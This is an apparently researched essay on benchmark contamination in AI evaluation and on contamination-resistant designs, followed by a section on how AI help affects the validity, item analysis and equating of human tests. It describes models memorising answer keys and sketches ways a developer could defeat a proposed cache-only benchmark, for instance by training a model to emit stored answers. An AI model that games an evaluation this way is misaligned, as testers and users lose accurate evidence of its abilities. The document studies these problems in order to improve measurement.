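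A model that finds an answer by searching leaves better evidence than one that saw it in training, because the tester can often see which pages it opened. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for leaked answers on six medical benchmarks in the records of AI research agents, programs that search the web repeatedly before answering. An automatic check of the records caught 83 per cent of the leaks on one benchmark with no false alarms, which is far better than most methods for detecting exposure in training.

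On the worst-affected benchmark, the main agent that Wang and colleagues studied opened pages containing both the question and the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions. It answered nearly all of those questions correctly. They estimate that such leaks raised scores by up to 4 per cent, though this assumes that the questions with leaked answers were no easier than the rest.

Frequent leaks don't necessarily inflate a score much. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and answer for 60 of 100 medical exam questions, but it scored 99 per cent with web search and 97 without, so it evidently didn't need the pages. It may have used medical knowledge or memorised the answers in training, and testers can't tell which from a record of its searches.

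Blocking the source of the leak is a better way to measure its effect. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) found that agents from the search company Perplexity came across leaked answers to about 3 per cent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects. When the researchers blocked the website hosting the answers, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 per cent. That changes the overall score by half a point at most, which matters only when the leading models' scores are very close.

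Testers can also take away web search. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that one model, MiniMax M2.5, answered 44.5 per cent of the questions from memory in BrowseComp, which is supposed to test how well a model searches. The model may have learned those facts in ordinary ways, but a good part of its score still does not depend on searching.

### What a clean result is worth

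If a model can recite the answer key, its score is poor evidence of ability, and no further test will change that. Finding no sign that a model has seen the questions raises confidence in its score much less than finding such a sign lowers it. Suppose half of all models have seen a certain benchmark, and a detection method flags 30 per cent of those models and 1 per cent of the others. A flag raises the chance that a model has seen the benchmark from 50 to 97 per cent, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 41 per cent.

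False alarms were common in the OLMo 2 trial, so a flag from LLM Dataset Inference on a similar benchmark would be very weak evidence that a model had seen the questions. As *EvalSafetyGap* points out, every method looks for past exposure and can't guarantee that a benchmark will stay clean, so a tester has to repeat the check whenever a developer trains a new model.

Some benchmarks are hard to replace, so testers can't always write new questions instead of trying to detect contamination. If researchers have given the same questions to every important model since 2021, changing them means losing the comparison with older models, many of which are no longer available to test. A set of questions about rare diseases may have taken scarce specialists years to write. A replacement can also have faults. When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended another set of programming tasks,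 SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer signs of contamination. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30 per cent of those tasks were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

For benchmarks like these, imperfect detection is better than none. A tester can report the score with and without the questions that a model seems to remember, so readers can see roughly how much those questions affect it. The tester should also publish the method's false positive rate and say whether the model's training data are more recent than the benchmark. Developers could help most by searching their own training data for the questions and letting an outsider check the search, since they can look at the data directly instead of guessing from the model's behaviour.

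## Which evaluation designs make leaked answers useless?

A model that has memorised an answer key gains little from it if the next test has different questions. Testers can write questions after the model's training has ended, have a program generate new ones on demand, or draw them from a bank too large and secret to memorise. They can also ask questions that nobody can answer yet, or replace questions with a game whose rules the model has to discover. All these designs protect the answers, but they do much less to stop a developer from training on material that resembles the test.

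### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a question first written after its training cutoff, the date on which its training data end. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) collects programming contest problems published since May 2023 and records their dates, so a tester can score each model only on problems published after its cutoff.

The older problems are useful too, because a sudden drop in the score at the cutoff suggests that the model had seen some of them. A DeepSeek coding model released shortly after August 2023 did much worse on problems published after that month, and GPT-4o did worse on problems published after its November 2023 cutoff. Both drops occurred mainly on problems from the website LeetCode, perhaps because people post so many solutions to them.

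But later contests may be harder. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) allows for this by subtracting the fall in scores of comparison models whose training ended after the newest problem. Their scores should fall from a particular date only if the problems get harder.

For one DeepSeek model, the unexplained fall was about five points, with an uncertainty range of −1 to 12. The fall was larger at dates two or three months before the cutoff than at the cutoff. Solutions from that spring may have reached the training data unevenly, but the study doesn't claim to have found a leak.

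MathArena, a project based at ETH Zurich, avoids much of this uncertainty by testing models within hours or days of a mathematics competition, before developers have time to train on the questions. The paper *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) reports results for more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

They also used the new contests to find inflated scores on old ones. The American competition AIME may be harder one year than the next, so they compared the models with the people who took it. A model that matched the top tenth of people in 2025 should also match the top tenth in 2024, unless it had been trained on the 2024 questions. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than expected from this comparison, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent competition.

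New questions sometimes resemble ones that have already been published. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME problems from 2025 already online, though these were mostly easy problems that made little difference to the results.

By 2026 most contests were too easy for the leading models, so MathArena began to take questions from new research papers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A model reads the abstracts of recent papers, discards about 95 per cent of them, and writes a question with a single answer from each promising paper. It then checks that the question includes everything needed to solve it and doesn't give the answer away. A person reviews the questions that remain. Each monthly edition costs about $100 in model fees and takes a day of someone's time. MathArena stops using each edition after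 three months. It also cuts off the models' internet access during the test, because the answers are in the papers.

Somebody has to keep paying for this. MathArena skipped its July 2026 edition because it lacked the money to create and run it.

Even when test questions are new, developers can also train models on older questions of the same type. Dekoninck and colleagues showed this by running their process on past papers to produce almost 6,000 questions. They then trained a small model on a larger model's answers. The small model gained 2.8 points on MathArena's questions with a single answer, and 10.6 points on a test of whether mathematical statements are true or false. Some of this is probably a real improvement in mathematics, but the model may also have learned what the false statements produced by this process tend to look like.

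In some fields, a new question also requires new knowledge. *LiveMedBench* (2026) found that 32 of 38 models scored lower on medical cases published after their cutoff than on the full set, although the largest fall was only about 4 per cent. Leaked answers could explain this, but so could changes in medical knowledge, which would make the newest cases harder even for a model that had never seen the answers to the old ones.

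### Questions that a program writes

Finding new questions takes work, so some testers have a program fill in a template. For example:

A tank holds *a* litres of water, and a tap adds *b* litres a minute. After how many minutes will it hold *c* litres?

answer = (*c* − *a*) / *b*

If *a* is 20, *b* is 5 and *c* is 80, the answer is 12. If the next version changes *a* to 35, *b* to 4 and *c* to 95, the answer is 15, and a model that has memorised "12" will get it wrong. But a model that has trained on thousands of versions can learn to subtract the first number from the third and divide by the second, without learning anything about tanks. The tester can catch this by changing the problem itself. If the tank in the second version also leaks one litre a minute, the answer becomes 60/3, or 20, but the learned formula still gives 15.

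*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to generate questions for 44 tasks. The 29 easiest cover basic arithmetic and statistics. The other 15 come in 117 variations, from number sequences to puzzles with many simultaneous constraints. Each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible questions, so if a developer trained a model on a billion of them, a randomly chosen new question would have at most a one in a million chance of being among them. The program also works out the answers, so there is no fixed answer key to leak. Of the 101 models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56 per cent on the hardest tasks and Llama 3.3 70B averaged 27 per cent.

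A model that learns to solve one kind of puzzle by training on it gains a real skill, but perhaps one that is useful for little else. Balunovic and colleagues therefore prefer new contest problems to new versions of old ones, which still call for the same reasoning.

The tester also has to decide whether to allow tools. A program produced the original answer, so a model that can write and run code may be able to write a similar program. Without tools, overall accuracy fell by 17 per cent for GPT-5 and 44 per cent for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

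A tester who already has good questions can have a model reword them. *Test of Time* (2025) did this with 400 LiveCodeBench problems, without changing the solutions. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had scored lower on original problems from after their training cutoffs, but with the reworded problems, their scores no longer clearly fell after the cutoffs. The new wording may have made the old problems unfamiliar, so that memory no longer helped. It may also have made the newer ones easier to understand.

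Steady scores on AI-written questions are weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the source material. This applies to MathArena, which uses AI-written questions and cites consistent scores on papers from before and after a model's release as a sign that contamination is limited.

### Banks too large to memorise

*LLMEval-Fair* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) relies on secrecy and a large question bank. The researchers collected exam questions from Chinese universities, and 78,009 remained after graduate students checked them. A model then expanded these to about 220,000, for instance by turning a multiple-choice question with four options into four fill-in-the-blank questions. For each test, the system draws 1,000 questions across ten subjects and sends them to the model being tested without the answers. Nearly 60 models took the test over 30 months, each at least three times.

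Drawing each test's questions at random from a large bank limits how much a partial leak helps. The company that runs the model has to receive the questions and could keep them. After three tests it would have 3,000, or 1.4 per cent of the bank, so memorising them would barely change the model's next score. Many of the questions are variants of one another, so those 3,000 could reveal something about nearly 4 per cent of the bank, which is still a small share.

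Zhang and colleagues tested whether models already knew the questions by hiding part of each one and counting how many out of 1,000 a model could complete. They did the same for public benchmarks, including the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval.

| Model | C-Eval questions completed | Private questions completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 224 | 179 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 136 | 80 |
| Doubao-1.5 | 117 | 76 |
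| Qwen3-32B | 72 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 62 | 48 |
| o3-mini | 45 | 75 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their bank resisted contamination. The figures for five of the six models support this, but every model completed some private questions, and o3-mini completed more private questions than C-Eval questions. Models can guess some missing text, as Anand found with competition problems. Some of the university exams may also have been online before the researchers collected them.

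The leading models all scored around 90 per cent. Zhang and colleagues think this reflects a limit on the knowledge current models can retain. Faulty questions or overly strict marking could produce the same ceiling, as faulty tests did in SWE-bench Verified, and outsiders could not check unpublished questions for faults. The researchers have since published the entire bank so that others can reproduce their results, but developers can now train on the questions, so the bank is no longer much use for testing new models.

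### Tests that a model can run on but not train on

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to publish a test that models can take but can't learn from, so that testers wouldn't have to choose between secrecy and openness. A model should answer the published version about as well as the original, but training on the published version should not improve the model.

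The proposal depends on how a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots, processes text. As it reads a question, it turns each word into lists of numbers called keys and values. It stores these in a cache so it doesn't have to reprocess the question for every word of its answer. To begin answering, it needs only the cache and one more list of numbers for the question's last word. But ordinary training needs the words themselves, because the model learns by predicting each word from the ones before it.

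The tester would therefore publish the cache, the extra list of numbers and the correct answers, but not the text of the questions. A developer who accidentally collected these files from the web would have the answers without readable questions.

Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge several obstacles. Attackers can sometimes recover the text from the cache, especially with older types of Transformer. Readers can't inspect the questions, so they need some other evidence that the published version is faithful. The cache also works only with the model that produced it, so testers would have to translate it for every other model, and errors could build up over a long answer.

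Storage is a smaller problem. With the model Llama 2 7B, the cache for 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) takes up 50 gigabytes, though compression could reduce this to about 350 megabytes. Al-Lawati and colleagues estimate that MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, would need about 3.7 gigabytes. The method doesn't work for models that aren't Transformers. It is also poorly suited to conversations and tests of AI agents, because the model's next input depends on what it has just done.

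Deliberate cheating would probably still be possible. A model that can answer a question from its cache can probably also follow an added instruction to repeat the question. A developer could also train a model to produce the published answer whenever it receives a certain cache, without recovering the question's words. The proposal would help most against accidental leaks, which are probably the most common kind, so it could be worthwhile even if it stops no deliberate cheating.

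### Questions about the future

If a test asks about future events, its answers can't leak because they don't exist yet. Metaculus uses questions like these to compare bots with professional forecasters. Such comparisons need many questions, because the outcome of one event gives little evidence about whether 70 per cent was a better forecast than 60.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write the questions. In late September and early October 2025, the agents used 2,500 texts, mostly news articles, and web searches to draft 14,073 questions about events up to the end of the year. Other agents rejected questions that were vague, trivial or hard to settle, and 1,499 remained after duplicates were removed. One question was whether Bulgaria would have at least eight F-16 fighter jets of a certain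 model by 31 December.

In January 2026, agents looked up what had happened. An expert checked 100 of their verdicts and found four mistakes. The table compares the models' Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of two simple strategies.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Always answering 50% | 0.250 |
| Always answering 29%, the share of events that happened | 0.207 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 |
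| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 |

Stronger models did better, which suggests that the questions measure something close to forecasting ability. Bosse and colleagues think the variety of these questions is an advantage over earlier benchmarks, including ForecastBench. In their view, earlier benchmarks rely either on people to write questions or on recurring data such as economic indicators, which tend to produce trivial questions or many with correlated outcomes.

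Their own questions also have a pattern that a model could exploit. For questions about whether a large institution would carry out an announced plan within three months, the answer was almost always no. A model could learn this from old questions and do better on new ones without any leaked answers.

The main drawback of using future events is the wait. Bosse and colleagues wrote their questions in autumn and had the results in late January, by which time newer models had appeared. Researchers can get results sooner by asking about past events and telling the model to forecast as if they had not happened yet, but later information can then get in. The model's training data may include the event, or a web search may return a page written before the event but updated afterwards.

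The choice of question can also reveal the answer. The question "Will the deputy transport minister resign by July?", dated December, suggests that she did resign, because few people would otherwise have thought to ask it.

Bosse and colleagues had agents research each question in late October 2025, saved the results, and gave them to every model, including ones released later. They also told the models that it was still October, but that instruction doesn't remove what a model learned from later news in training. Gemini 3 Pro came out near the end of the year, so its first place is reliable only if its training data ended before the events.

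Even the saved research may contain a few answers, because the agents began it on 21 October and some questions covered events from 15 October. The researchers also tried breaking each question into smaller ones, which improved Gemini 3 Pro's score on a sample of 500 questions from 0.141 to 0.132 (lower is better). But they did the extra research two days later, so newer information may explain part of the gain.

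### Problems that nobody has solved

An unsolved problem has no answer to leak, and if a solution is easy to check, the tester can mark it as soon as someone solves the problem. For example, mathematicians don't know how many equal spheres can touch a central one in twelve dimensions without overlapping. If a model produces an arrangement that seems to beat the record, anyone can check it by calculating the distances between the spheres.

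Dekoninck and colleagues suggest extending this to proofs. The tester would write an open problem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and ask the model to prove or disprove the statement. The model could pass only by solving the problem. The tester still has to translate the problem into Lean correctly, because a small mistake can turn a famous problem into an easy one.

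MathArena doesn't yet use open problems in this way, but it comes close. Of the 57 questions in the August 2026 edition of its single-answer test, 25 came from papers that had just resolved an open problem. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 96.5 per cent on that edition, missing about two questions on average. It therefore found nearly all the answers mathematicians had only just discovered, although it didn't have to prove them.

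MathArena's proof test is harder. Models must write full Lean proofs of new results from papers. On the 53 problems in the September edition, Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest with 47.2 per cent, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8 per cent. MathArena kept only problems whose proofs seemed reasonable to write in Lean, because models scored close to zero without this filter.

Testers can't apply that filter to an unsolved problem, because nobody knows how hard it is. If every model fails, testers can't rank the models or tell whether any came close. If one model solves it and the proof is published, the problem is no longer a fair test for the next model. Unsolved problems are therefore better for showing that a model can do something new than for comparing many models.

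### Games without instructions

All the designs so far ask a question and mark the answer. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark made of games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning, so the player has to find out by trying things. The foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them completed.

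The score depends on how few actions the model needs. If a fairly good human player completes a level in *h* actions and the model takes *a*, then

level score = (*h* / *a*)²,

with a small bonus for beating the human. If the human needs 10 actions, a model that takes 20 scores 25 per cent and a model that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. A model that wins by trying everything therefore earns very little.

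The foundation chose games after two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, proved easier to prepare for than it had hoped. Each question in those benchmarks showed a model a few examples of one grid of colours turning into another, and the model had to apply the same rule to a new grid. The official questions were secret, but they resembled the published ones. The foundation believes models had trained on enormous numbers of similar puzzles, possibly AI-generated ones.

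Its evidence includes a test in which Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours, although the prompt contained only the numbers and didn't name the benchmark. This doesn't show that the model's training data included any secret question, but the data evidently covered the format well.

For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation published 25 games and kept 110 secret. It made the secret games harder and gave them different rules, so practising on the public ones should help less. It also doesn't report official scores on the public games, because developers can tailor software to them. Researchers at Duke University wrote software to help models play three of the public games. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 per cent on one other public game and left it at 0 on another.

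Some risk of a leak remains, because the foundation has to send games to the model developer's servers to test a commercial model. The foundation uses 55 of the secret games for these tests and guards the other 55 more closely.

### A secret test can still become easy

In March 2026 no leading model scored even 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. By November, one had scored 100 per cent.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
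|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The March figure comes from the foundation's paper and the May one from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the November scores on the standard setup in his reviews of the two models, and ARC Prize's *Results* lists the higher scores.

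In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes from one move to the next. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, as the developer intended. The Decoder reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent, the official setup was discarding its reasoning after each action. OpenAI argued that the score reflected the setup as well as the model.

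Results for GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI's argument. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scores 17.5 per cent on the standard setup at low reasoning effort, and 98 per cent on the adapted one. The foundation now publishes results from both setups. The standard setup gives every model the same conditions, while the adapted one is probably closer to how people use these models.

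The adapted setup doesn't explain the whole rise, since scores on the standard setup also rose from under 1 per cent to between 70 and 79 per cent. There is also no sign that the games leaked. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96 per cent of levels. Its notes show that it worked out each game's rules and recorded them in its own shorthand.

Developers may have trained their models on similar games, as the foundation suspects they did with its earlier puzzles, but a model that can handle 55 unfamiliar games has learned something more general than a list of answers. Keeping answers secret helps keep scores valid, but the test can still become too easy. When the best models score close to 100 per cent, their scores may be valid without showing which model is better.

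### Easy questions, asked again

When the best models get nearly every question right, a tester can still tell them apart without writing harder questions. One way is to ask each question several times, or in slightly different forms, and give credit only if the model is right every time.

Suppose two models answer correctly 98 and 99 per cent of the time and make errors at random. If a question counts only when a model answers it correctly ten times in a row, they will score about 82 and 90 per cent. If a model always fails on the same few questions, repeating them won't change its score. The stricter score therefore gives a better idea of how far a user could rely on the model for the same simple task every day.

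Requiring consistent answers across variants of a question also makes a leaked answer less useful, because a model that has memorised one answer still has to get the other variants right. As with the water tank, though, a developer could train a model on many similar variants.

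## What can a redesigned test no longer tell us?

A test can withstand AI help and leaked answers and still be less informative than the one it replaced. Anthropic, for instance, had to give up realism when it replaced its programming test with puzzles. A new test also makes it harder to compare this year's results with last year's, and its format may lower some people's marks for reasons unrelated to their ability.

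### From a score to a decision

An employer who hires based on a test relies on several claims, and the decision is sound only if all of them are true. The measurement theorist Michael Kane treats these claims as steps in an argument, each of which needs evidence. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) uses four steps. The table applies them to an invented employer who sets a debugging exercise and hires everyone who scores at least 70.

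| Step | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Scoring | The mark reflects the applicant's debugging, not a chatbot's |
| Generalisation | The applicant would get a similar mark on other debugging exercises |
| Extrapolation | People who do well on these exercises also do well in the job |
| Decision | 70 is a sensible and fair place to draw the line |

AI help mostly undermines the scoring step. An employer who replaces a debugging task with a puzzle that AI can't solve repairs that step, but weakens the extrapolation from test scores to job performance if the job doesn't involve such puzzles.

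Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024), in *Validity matters more than cheating*, argue that universities should treat cheating as one of several threats to validity. A mark is misleading if the student cheated, if the test leaves out half the subject, or if a capable student can't cope with the format. A measure that reduces cheating can therefore make a test less valid overall. For example, a realistic take-home assignment may still look like a better test of the subject than a secure multiple-choice exam, even though it gives students plenty of chances to cheat.

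On this view, a student whose work doesn't show what they can do gets no credit for it, and nobody has to prove bad intent. Dawson and colleagues call this "simply assessment, not punishment", though they admit that a student who has to leave university may not feel the difference.

Dawson and colleagues say that their approach works only where students have to meet a fixed standard. If an employer is choosing ten people out of a hundred, a cheat who gets in takes an honest applicant's job, so fairness matters as well as validity. They also don't settle how much cheating a university should accept to make a task more realistic. They point out that there is no accepted measure of how well anti-cheating methods work, which makes that trade-off hard to calculate.

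### Choosing tasks because AI does them badly

One way to make AI help useless is to test things AI can't do. *ChatGPT and Gemini participated in the Korean College Scholastic Ability Test* (2025) recommends this after trying both models on earth science questions from the university entrance exam. The models had trouble with visual data, so the paper suggests questions in which background knowledge points to a plausible wrong answer and only a careful look at the diagram gives the right one.

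Reading diagrams is part of earth science, so an exam can include a few questions that require it without harm. But if examiners raised the share of these questions from 20 to 80 per cent because AI could answer the others, a student who understands plate tectonics but reads diagrams slowly would get a much lower mark than before. Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe (2026), in *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)*, distinguish two faults that such an exam could have. It could leave out part of the subject (construct underrepresentation), and its marks could depend on something outside the subject, such as eyesight (construct-irrelevant variance).

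Other lecturers have students criticise a chatbot's answer. In the keynote speech *Assessment Design for a time of AI*, Dawson (2025) accepts that this skill matters but warns that it can't replace assessment of the subject itself. He doesn't want universities to hand out "bad AI degrees".

Peh and colleagues looked for tasks that AI can't do and found few. They work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. To screen questions, they gave them to a current model in the ways a lazy candidate might, such as pasting in the whole task, pasting it in pieces or passing on each new message. The model handled many traditional sources of difficulty. It identified a conflict between two figures in all ten runs, and corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source.

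A candidate who pasted the task into the AI failed ten of the first 16 questions, but only three of those ten worked against every lazy strategy. Most of the others relied on follow-up questions that candidates answer with the AI switched off.

Peh and colleagues conclude that people still have to notice information that arrives later, know whose decision something is, finish the work for whoever receives it and understand what they have sent. These abilities matter in many jobs, but the test deliberately supplies every fact about the job that a candidate needs, so an accountant's high score is not evidence that she knows any tax law. There is also no evidence yet that the scores predict good work. The evidence so far covers only the scoring step and the pass mark, and it comes from simulated candidates.

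A tester can limit this drift by deciding what the test has to cover before checking what AI can do. Suppose a course has ten topics, and a chatbot can answer any reasonable question on four of them. An exam on only the other six would resist AI but leave out much of the course. The university could instead keep all ten topics and examine the first four under supervision, which costs more.

### Finding the questions that AI distorts

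Before changing a question, a tester needs to know whether AI affects it more than the others. Testing specialists can check this with differential item functioning, a method they normally use to look for questions that are unfair to a particular group. For example, a maths question with difficult wording may be harder for second-language students than for native speakers who are equally good at maths. The method takes people with similar scores on the rest of the test and compares how each group did on that question.

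Suppose that, among students who got 15 of the other 21 questions right, 50 per cent of those working alone and 80 per cent of those with a chatbot answer a certain question correctly. The odds of a correct answer are 1 to 1 without the chatbot and 4 to 1 with it, so the odds ratio is 4. If both groups had the same odds, the ratio would be 1. A statistical model can make this comparison across all levels of ability:

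ln(odds of a correct answer) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*R* + *b*₂*G* + *b*₃*RG*

Here *R* is the score on the rest of the test, and *G* is 1 for people with the chatbot and 0 for people without it. If *b*₂ and *b*₃ are both zero, the question works the same way for both groups. If *b*₂ is positive and *b*₃ is zero, the chatbot raises the odds of a correct answer by the same factor for everyone. A nonzero *b*₃ means that the chatbot's effect changes with ability.

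In 2026, Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues used this method to compare students with chatbots in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. In their data, 931 high-school students took a 22-question chemistry test, and more than 4,800 applicants answered 40 questions from a university entrance exam. Six chatbots took each test 20 times.

The method flagged ten questions on each test. On the chemistry test, chatbots did better than equally able students on four of these and worse on six. The table gives the raw success rates on some of the flagged questions.

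| Chemistry question | Students right | Chatbots right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether mass changes in an experiment | 48% | 98% |
| Concentration after several steps | 43% | 92% |
| Models of particles in a solution | 92% | 48% |
| Mass of a substance from a volume of gas | 83% | 46% |
| Gas volumes "measured under the same conditions" | 78% | 37% |

Two chemistry specialists looked for patterns in the flagged questions. They thought chatbots were better at applying formal rules, and students were better at reading diagrams, noticing subtle wording and keeping track of long calculations. However, they didn't examine the other questions, which may have had the same features without any difference between chatbots and students.

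If an examiner kept only the questions on which chatbots did badly, the test would lose the question about conservation of mass, a basic idea that half the students got wrong. The gas-volume question is a better candidate to keep because it tests chemistry as well as careful reading. A student has to see that "under the same conditions" makes the volumes proportional to the number of molecules.

The method can raise false alarms. Zeinfeld and colleagues checked for these by replacing the chatbots with random groups of students 50 times. Their preferred version of the method flagged nothing on the entrance exam but repeatedly flagged three chemistry questions, including one of the ten from the main analysis. Scores on those three barely correlated with scores on the rest of the test, so the researchers recommend ignoring flags on such questions. They also combined chatbots from different generations,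 and the newer ones scored much higher, so some of the weaknesses in the table may already be gone.

A bigger limitation is that these chatbots were tested without students. A student may consult one only when unsure, or may spot its mistakes, so the effect of AI help could be quite different. To measure that effect, an examiner would have to give AI to a random half of the students.

Even then, the method finds only questions that AI affects more or less than the rest. If a chatbot raised the odds of a correct answer equally on every question, it would also raise the scores used to match students, and the method might flag nothing. The examiner could avoid this by matching students on questions they had all answered under supervision.

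An examiner who removes the questions that chatbots answer unusually well or badly also loses a way to detect chatbots. Strugatski and Alexandron (2024), in *Applying Item Response Theory to Distinguish Between Human and Generative AI Responses*, found that chatbots were more likely than people to miss easy multiple-choice questions while getting hard ones right. This pattern can help show whether a chatbot answered a test, even when the test contains no prose. The method becomes less useful as more students rely on chatbots, because it looks for rare answer patterns.

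Models may also answer a question for different reasons than people do. *Position* (2025), which argues against giving models tests made for humans, gives the example of a personality questionnaire item that asks whether someone is inventive. Open-mindedness explains about 36 per cent of the variation in people's answers, but only about 6 per cent of the variation in a language model's. The item is therefore much weaker evidence of open-mindedness in a model, even if the model answers exactly as a person would.

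### Comparing people who took different versions

Changing the questions every year makes leaked answers less useful, but a mark of 70 may then be harder to get one year than the next. Kolen (1988) asks whether a student who scored higher on an easier version has achieved more. Most testing programmes for university entrance deal with this by equating, which adjusts scores for the difficulty of the version.

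When group A takes version 1 of a test and group B takes version 2, a common way to compare their scores is to put some of the same questions in both versions. *Educational Measurement Fifth Edition Chapter 11* (2026), part of a standard reference work, lists this among the main designs for groups that may differ in ability.

| Group | Average on the shared questions | Average on the other questions |
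|---|---|---|
| A (version 1) | 60% | 58% |
| B (version 2) | 70% | 64% |

Version 2 is about four points harder than version 1, so a fair comparison adds about four points to its scores. Group B, which took version 2, did ten points better than the other group on the shared questions, which were equally hard for everyone. If the two versions had been equally difficult, group B should also have done about ten points better on the other questions, scoring about 68 per cent. It scored 64 per cent, which was only six points better.

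This simple calculation assumes that a ten-point lead on the shared questions means a ten-point lead on the rest. The *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to a software package for equating, explains that the method relies on the shared questions to account for all of the difference in ability between the groups. The shared questions therefore need to cover the same material as the rest of the test, including the topics that AI does well.

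### Shared questions can leak

The shared questions have to appear at least twice, so people who take the first version can pass them on. Suppose a leak raises group B's average on the shared questions from 70 to 78 per cent, while its average on the other questions stays at 64. Group B seems 18 points better than group A, so the tester expects it to get 76 per cent on the other questions if the versions were equally hard, and concludes that version 2 is 12 points harder. Everyone who took version 2 then gets eight points too many, including people who never saw the leak.

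AI can cause the same error without any leak. If people answer the shared questions at home and chatbots improve between the two tests, group B will look more able than it is. Supervising only the shared questions would help, but people would then take different parts of the test under different conditions.

Testers can reduce the risk by drawing different shared questions each time from a large pool of questions whose difficulty they already know. They can also compare two new versions without shared questions by giving each version to a random half of the same group, because the halves should be equally able. This shows which version is harder but doesn't link either one to last year's test.

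A test that allows AI can change even if its questions stay the same. Peh and colleagues treat a switch to a new AI model as a new version of the test. If *c* is the chance that a candidate passes a question by relying on AI alone, and *F* is the chance that the candidate can do the human part, then

chance of passing = *c* + (1 − *c*)*F*.

Suppose a candidate's chance of passing through skill alone, *F*, is 40 per cent. If a new model raises the chance that AI alone passes, *c*, from 10 to 50 per cent, the candidate's chance of passing rises from 46 to 70 per cent without any gain in skill. The test also becomes less precise, because more people pass whether or not they have the skill. With questions of medium difficulty, a tester needs (1 + *c*)/(1 − *c*) times as many to get the same precision as if AI alone never passed, so the multiple rises from 1.2 to 3. To compare candidates from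 before and after the new model, the tester needs shared questions that the model doesn't affect, such as those that candidates answer with the AI switched off.

### How AI benchmark makers compare scores

People who test AI models can often give the same models different tests instead of reusing questions. A person who takes two long tests may get tired or learn from the first, but a tester can run the same model on both without either problem. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this method to put different parts of a benchmark on one scale, and notes that human test takers can rarely answer every question.

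Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, linked 38 benchmarks through 179 models, each tested on at least four of them. They assume that

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *a* is how sharply scores rise with capability. They put GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4o's at 1.77. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and an *a* of 3, GPT-5 would score 88 per cent and GPT-4o 33 per cent. If the difficulty rose to 3, they would score 26 and 2 per cent. The formula treats GPT-5's 88 on the easy benchmark and 26 on the hard one as signs of the same capability. Epoch AI uses this approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, and *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) does something similar with a separate curve for each benchmark.

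One number can't describe a model that is good at some things and bad at others. On the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the formula predicted too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Contamination also distorts the results. If the models that link two benchmarks have memorised answers to the old one, the new one will seem harder than it is, and models that take only the new one will be rated too highly. Leaked shared questions cause the same error in exams for people.

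Linking the results of an old and a new test also requires enough systems that have taken both. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a system can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared two versions of this test using seven systems that had taken both. A system that scored twice as high as another on the old version scored about 2.3 times as high on the new one, with an uncertainty range of 2.0 to 2.6. Someone who joined the two sets of results without adjusting them could therefore mistake the change of test for faster progress. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a 10 per cent difference in the slope between the versions would require about 31 shared systems, which may be hard to arrange once developers have withdrawn older models.

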